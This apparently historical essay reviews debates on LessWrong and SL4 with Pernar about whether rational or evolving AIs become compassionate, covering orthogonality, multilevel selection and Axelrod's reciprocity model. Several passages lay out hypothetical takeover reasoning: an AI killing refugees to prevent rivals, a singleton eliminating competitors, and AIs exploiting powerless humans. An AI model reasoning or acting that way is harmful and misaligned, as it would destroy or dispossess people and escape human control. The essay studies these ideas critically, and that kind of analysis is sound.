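Yudkowsky had discussed convergent subgoals in *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, and pointed out that being convergent gives a subgoal no special authority within a particular goal system. Most travelers need money, but someone who has arrived with a prepaid ticket home won't look for a cash machine just because most other travelers would. Likewise, even if compassion helped 99 percent of possible AIs, an AI in the remaining one percent would have no reason to adopt it.

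It is not clear that compassion is convergent, and the desire for resources may well lead away from it. Yudkowsky also put it to Caplan that a paperclip maximizer doesn't hate you, but you are made of atoms that it could use for paperclips, so it gives something up by leaving you alive.

Pernar could point out that humans have come to value means as ends. We enjoy food, sex and status for their own sake, although natural selection favored these desires only because they led to descendants. Compassion may have the same history, so an AI that learned compassion as a useful habit might also come to value it for itself. This couldn't happen to the idealized paperclip maximizer, which recalculates everything from its final goal, but it could happen to a system whose builders shape its behavior by trial and error and never write down a goal. Yudkowsky's remark about subgoals is less decisive for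 such a system. However, the AI could come to value resources or power for themselves in the same way. When Roko, a LessWrong contributor, proposed adopting universally useful subgoals as final values, others called the result unfriendly AI.

### Better arguments for Pernar's side

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers connects the question to an old dispute between Hume's and Kant's views of reason. On Hume's view, reason serves whatever goals we have, so a more rational machine need not have better ones. Kant thought that reason itself limits what we may aim at, and if he was right, a more rational machine should have better values. Pernar appeals to Kant, and examples of strange possible minds cannot refute that appeal, because a Kantian will say that a paperclip maximizer is very capable but not fully rational. But Pernar then has to show that self-improvement makes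 an AI rational in Kant's sense. An AI can become powerful just by getting better at prediction and planning, which are the skills a paperclip maximizer would want to improve.

Ben Goertzel, whose account of growth Pernar had used in his paper, had different doubts. Goertzel had long defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, which allows any complex goal. In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he calls this a limitation of how we now model intelligence. He considers turning all matter into images of Mickey Mouse a stupid goal, however cleverly an AI pursues it. One reader took Goertzel to mean that an AI would eventually ask what its utility function was for, find no answer, and choose a new one based on its experience and its understanding of universal laws. Humans sometimes give up a goal this way, but when we ask what a goal is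 for, we are usually comparing it with something else we care about, and a paperclip maximizer has no other goal to compare with its own.

Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) gives a probably better reason to doubt that goals stay fixed. Taylor argues that real agents don't divide neatly into a part for beliefs and a part for values. An agent describes its goals using its concepts, and those concepts change as it learns. A paperclip, for instance, is a thing for holding paper together in an office. An AI that has replaced all the offices with machinery, and now thinks in terms of physics that we don't have, must decide what still counts as a paperclip, and its original goal may not settle the question. Greater intelligence could therefore change what the AI values. This is a good argument against the strongest form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and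 goals are completely independent. But Taylor doesn't conclude that all minds end up with the same values, and the argument gives no reason to expect compassion in particular.

Existing AI systems also provide some evidence. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then worked out which utility function best fitted the choices. More capable models had more consistent preferences, and those preferences were more alike. Pernar predicted this sort of convergence, but developers also train these models on much of the same text, which could explain it. Some of the preferences were also not very compassionate, since some models valued human lives differently depending on the country people lived in.

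Pernar might therefore have done better to argue from how people build AI than from rationality. The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, but people may be able to build very few of them. A LessWrong commenter suggested that the most feasible AIs would have very simple built-in values and learn everything else, so programmers might find it almost impossible to make one maximize paperclips. If such an AI learned mostly from humans, it might pick up some compassion. But the commenter thought programming an AI to maximize human utility would be even harder, so programmers could not count on giving it a good goal either.

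The paperclip maximizer refutes the claim that any sufficiently rational AI must be compassionate, but it is little evidence of how often AIs will lack compassion. Counting possible minds doesn't help estimate this, because nobody picks an AI at random from all possible minds. Developers choose how to train their AIs, and competition among AIs may then affect which ones last.

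## The objection that evolution selects for fitness, not goodness

Pernar expected competition to weed out AIs without compassion. His critics doubted this because competition may preserve traits that nobody would call good, and it may stop altogether once one AI is too strong to have rivals. SL4 members had argued about both possibilities in 2004, about three years before the dispute with Pernar, and both came up again on LessWrong in 2009.

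### Fit but not good

On LessWrong, CronDAS imagined runaway nanobots (microscopic self-replicating robots) destroying all life on Earth. The nanobots would clearly be "fitter" than the life they replaced, but CronDAS did not see what that had to do with goodness.

Pernar's paper contained a similar warning about runaway fitness, but his reply to CronDAS did not mention the nanobots. In the open thread, he gave a test that might apply to them: a utility function is irrational if pursuing it eventually leaves the agent unable to produce any more utility. Nanobots that ate everything and then ran out of material would fail this test. But destroying other life doesn't always end that way. Over two billion years ago, cyanobacteria began to fill the air with oxygen, which was probably poisonous to much of the life around them, and their descendants still live in nearly every pond.

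In 2004, SL4 members discussed a less violent way that evolution could favor fitness over goodness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written an essay on how evolution toward greater ability could still end badly, for instance if hardworking minds with no interest in humor, love, art or friendship outcompeted everyone else. Michael Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, agreed with much of it. He thought purely rational agents would always achieve their goals more efficiently than minds with humanlike experience, so unrestricted competition would ultimately fill the universe with selfish replicators. He was surer of this than anyone had grounds to be, but the objection requires only that some of the things we value take time or energy that a competitor could save.

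Wilson also had a view of morality nearly opposite to Pernar's. He thought that when agents have conflicting goals, the default result, determined by physics, is that whoever has more of the relevant resources wins. The purpose of morality, in his view, is to replace this result with a better one.

Yudkowsky had used Pernar's own example, food, to separate what selection favors from what creatures value. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, from November 2007, he points out that an animal can't foresee that eating fat now will get its young through the winter. Animals instead evolved brains that find the taste of fatty food rewarding. Pernar concluded from much the same facts that "good" means fit, while Yudkowsky concluded that the animal cares about the taste and not about its fitness. What a creature values can therefore stop serving its fitness when circumstances change, as when people use contraception.

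### Where compassion came from

Pernar's main answer was that compassion is itself fit, and he cited its separate appearance in several religions as evidence. CronDAS replied that compassion had evolved only once, as part of mammalian biology, and asked for an example of an intelligent non-mammal with compassion. Pernar thought this demanded too much, because humans are the only known species with human-level rationality. He considered his evidence "as good as it gets for now" because the founders of the religions had lived so far apart.

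If humans are a sample of one, though, four human religions can't be four independent tests, because they could all have drawn on the same inherited feelings. They also may not have been isolated from each other. Historians have long debated how much Persian religion influenced the Judaism in which Jesus grew up.

Robin suggested that finding similar norms in dogs would be better evidence, since humans are much the same everywhere and it isn't surprising that they have similar ideas. Pernar took this as an objection and said it bordered on the random. Robin then explained that it was meant to help him. Dogs and wolves, and perhaps some birds, behave in ways that look a little like morality, which suggests that the evolution of social animals encourages it.

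The birds are also evidence against CronDAS's claim that compassion evolved only once. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago and probably had very little social life, so helpful behavior probably arose separately in the two groups. But all these animals raise their young or live in groups, and Robin added that AIs may not face the same pressures.

Pernar also quoted Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man*. Darwin concedes that a high standard of morality gives a person little or no advantage over others in the same tribe. But he says a tribe with many loyal, obedient, brave and sympathetic members "would be victorious over other tribes", and this would be natural selection. On this account, sympathy spreads because it helps a tribe win wars. That gives the winners no reason to be kind to the tribe they defeat, and humans facing a superior AI would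 be more like the losing tribe.

### How altruism can spread

Darwin's argument, in which tribes compete as well as individuals, is an early version of multilevel selection. Pernar cited the biologist David Sloan Wilson, its best-known defender, and said that anyone who reviewed the evidence would find it hard to keep calling the idea flawed.

In an example with invented numbers, two groups have 100 members each, with 80 altruists in Group A and 20 in Group B. Altruists help everyone around them, which leaves them with fewer offspring than the non-altruists in their own group, but everyone does better in the group with more altruists.

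| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring of altruists | 80 × 9 = 720 | 20 × 3 = 60 | 780 |
| Offspring of others | 20 × 10 = 200 | 80 × 4 = 320 | 520 |
| Altruists in the next generation | 78% | 16% | 60% |

Altruists lose ground within each group and still rise from 50 to 60 percent overall, because Group A grows so much faster. An equation that George Price developed in the early 1970s separates the two effects:

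change in share = (0.81 − 0.16) / 6.5 = 0.10

The 0.81 is the covariance between a group's share of altruists and its average number of offspring, and it measures selection between groups. The 0.16 measures the altruists' losses within groups. Divided by 6.5, the average number of offspring per individual, these figures mean that competition between groups raises the altruists' share of the population by about 12.5 percentage points and competition within groups lowers it by about 2.5.

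This can't continue for long if the groups stay separate. If the numbers of offspring per individual remain the same, the altruists' overall share peaks at about 70 percent in the fourth generation. That assumption favors the altruists, because their help becomes scarcer as their share falls. By then nearly everyone belongs to Group A, where altruists are still losing ground, and after twenty generations their overall share is down to about 33 percent. Mixing everyone together and forming large new groups at random doesn't help either. Every group would then have about the same share of altruists, so they would still lose ground within each group but no longer gain from competition between groups.

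Altruists therefore have to keep ending up together. This can happen if relatives live near each other, if altruists choose one another as partners, or if selfish groups die out quickly and altruistic groups send out settlers to replace them. Too much migration undermines altruism, because a selfish newcomer does very well among altruists.

Yudkowsky thought nature rarely meets these conditions. His essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (November 2007) is about biologists who, before the 1960s, expected predators to limit their own breeding to avoid running out of prey. A fox that restrained itself would leave fewer cubs than one that didn't, and groups of foxes would have to die out implausibly often to make up for this. He thought the biologists had imagined a solution that appealed to them as humans and then credited evolution with it.

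The essay also describes a laboratory experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade created the conditions for selection between groups by repeatedly selecting groups of insects for low numbers. The adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than to breed less. So even when selection between groups is strong enough to work, it may favor a horrible way of keeping numbers low instead of restraint.

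Humans are a better case for Pernar than foxes or insects. People copy their neighbors and punish cheats, which reduces the advantage of selfishness within a group and preserves differences between groups. Multilevel selection may well have helped make us kind, but it favors whatever helps one group outdo another, and Darwin's list of virtues includes obedience as well as sympathy.

### Whether selection would act on a dominant AI

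All of this assumes that selection is acting. In January 2004, on SL4, Yudkowsky and Perry Metzger disagreed about whether it would act on superintelligences at all. Metzger had compared getting rid of selection to getting rid of gravity. As long as resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their characteristics, he argued, there will be selection pressure. Yudkowsky replied that a noticeable amount of it requires much more:

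- limited resources, and frequent death to free them up
- several competing types with heritable characteristics
- substantial variation in those characteristics
- substantial variation in reproductive success
- a correlation between the characteristics and that success
- many generations of all this

Metzger (2004), in *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, disputed nearly every item. He wrote that many single-celled organisms evolve without a fixed lifespan, that variation will arise by itself, and that small advantages compound. He is right about small advantages, since a type that grows 1 percent faster per generation doubles relative to its rivals in about 70 generations. His point about single cells is weaker. They may not die of old age, but they die frequently from starvation, predators and viruses.

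Metzger also denied that selection needs genes, because companies and investment strategies evolve without them. He expected future beings to design their descendants instead of relying on blind mutation. That may support Yudkowsky's position more than Metzger's, because a designer that wants its successors to share its goals can check every copy for errors, which leaves very little variation in goals for selection to act on. Yudkowsky also argued that selection uses up variation, and that intelligence improves designs vastly faster than selection does.

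Metzger mentioned Russian experiments on domesticating wild animals as evidence that selection can work within a dozen generations. The best-known one quickly produced tame foxes, but the experimenters had chosen that direction by letting only the tamest foxes breed.

Philosophers have since had much the same argument about AI. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks argued that advanced AIs in a competitive economy will meet biologist Richard Lewontin's three minimal conditions for natural selection: variation, differences in fitness and heritability. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, argues that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. It says developers could select AIs for docility, as breeders do with animals, but that AIs that escaped supervision and reproduced by themselves would be a grave danger. Both sides expect undirected selection to make AIs selfish,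 whereas Pernar expected the opposite.

Metzger's case also works only if there is more than one competitor. This is why Kaj Sotala had restricted Pernar's argument to a "soft takeoff", in which many AIs develop slowly and selection can act on them. In a "hard takeoff", one AI or a few take control quickly, and Sotala thought we would then "simply get a paperclip maximizer".

A commenter on LessWrong thought the argument would also fail in a slow takeoff. The commenter saw no reason why an AI that keeps improving itself and pursues a single goal would let other AIs exist and threaten it. They could offer it nothing it couldn't do for itself, unless there were a low limit on what any one AI could ever do alone. Trade could still benefit the AI, since even someone who is better at every task can gain by leaving some of the work to others. But the AI might gain still more by taking the others'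 resources and running more copies of itself.

SL4 members had discussed an example of this in 2004, when someone suggested escaping a hostile AI by spaceship. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would be safer if it killed the refugees, who might build a rival AI on board. Wilson added that even another unfriendly AI would be unwelcome, since "the paperclip optimiser does not want to compete with a wingnut optimiser".

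### Ending the competition

Some critics wanted to stop evolution deliberately. CronDAS suggested we could in principle do this by forming a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single agent or order that no rival can challenge. Pernar called this "the typical Bostromian reply" and said a detailed critique of Bostrom was coming. Wedrifid complained that Pernar had only named the idea after someone and then dropped it.

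Pernar asked wedrifid how long anyone could ignore evolution and get away with it. Wedrifid answered that it was probably about 40 years, depending on when someone built a general AI. After that, wedrifid argued, adapting to evolutionary pressure would be useless, because humans have slow neurons, can hold about seven things in mind, and could never compete with a superintelligence. "Evolution created us", wedrifid wrote, but it would also kill us "unless we kill it first". The only plausible hope wedrifid saw was a system that dominated all its competitors and let humans live because someone had programmed it to.

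Pernar compared this to religious people who ignore global warming because they expect the rapture. He argued that evolution is a force of nature and that nobody can ignore it forever. Wedrifid answered that gravity is a force of nature too, and that it was time to reach escape velocity. Pernar replied that resisting evolution is more like hovering a space shuttle at 10 kilometers, which works only until the fuel runs out. Wedrifid could almost agree that we should align ourselves with evolution, provided that this included obliterating every competitor and then doing whatever we liked.

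Pernar's comparison is partly misleading because selection pressure comes from rivals, while gravity pulls on the shuttle whether or not anything else is in the sky. A singleton that spent a tenth of its resources on preventing rivals would have less for other purposes, but no rival would be there to exploit the difference.

Pernar's doubt that a singleton would last is more plausible. It might meet aliens, as Tim Tyler suggested, or spread so far that its parts came to compete with each other. But later competition would not help the people living under the first powerful AI. If a paperclip maximizer killed everyone and lost to a more compassionate rival a million years later, Pernar's long-run prediction would have come true, but humanity would still be extinct.

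A singleton could therefore be the disaster Sotala described or the protection wedrifid hoped for, depending on its goals. Selection could not correct those goals while the singleton remained unchallenged, so its builders would have to get them right.

### Cooperation with the powerless

Biology supports a weaker version of Pernar's view. A shorter essay, also called *The Selfish Machine*, describes ruthless competition as the default outcome of natural selection, but allows that altruism can evolve through kin selection, where animals help relatives who share their genes, or reciprocal altruism, where they help those who help them in return. An AI might regard its copies as something like kin, but humans would have to rely mostly on reciprocity.

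In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied how reciprocity can arise among selfish agents. Suppose two agents deal with each other repeatedly. Each gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. An agent that cheats a cooperating partner gets 5 for that round, after which the partner never cooperates again. If *w* is the probability that there will be another round, an agent that always cooperates can expect 3/(1 − *w*) points, and one that cheats can expect 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is at least as good whenever *w* is one half or more, so selfish agents who expect to keep meeting have a reason to treat each other well.

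This holds only if the partner can stop cooperating. If it can't, the cheat gets 5 points every round, or 5/(1 − *w*) in total, which is more than cooperation yields for any value of *w*. AIs could therefore always treat one another fairly and still take whatever they wanted from humans.

Robin raised this problem with Pernar in 2009, arguing that even if every sufficiently rational AI had certain features in common, that would not establish how it would treat "much less powerful beings". Pernar's answer did not address this. He quoted a comment from elsewhere in the thread about which values agents will hold when they fill the universe. Robin later asked whether the proof assumed that an AI would need other beings' cooperation to get what it most wanted. Pernar replied with his short derivation of "ensure continued co-existence", which doesn't mention how powerful the AI is.

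People sometimes protect creatures that can't retaliate. In a later LessWrong discussion, a contributor named Remmelt argued that evolutionary pressure would eventually lead some descendants of even friendly AIs to destroy the biosphere for parts and living space. Someone offered the cattle of India as a counterexample, since people could eat them but the Hindu majority has never accepted it. Remmelt replied that examples from current society leave out essential parts of the argument, which is about machines that can sustain themselves without us. The cattle show that a stronger species can restrain itself, but religious belief is what protects them, and reciprocity alone would not give an AI a comparable reason to spare us.
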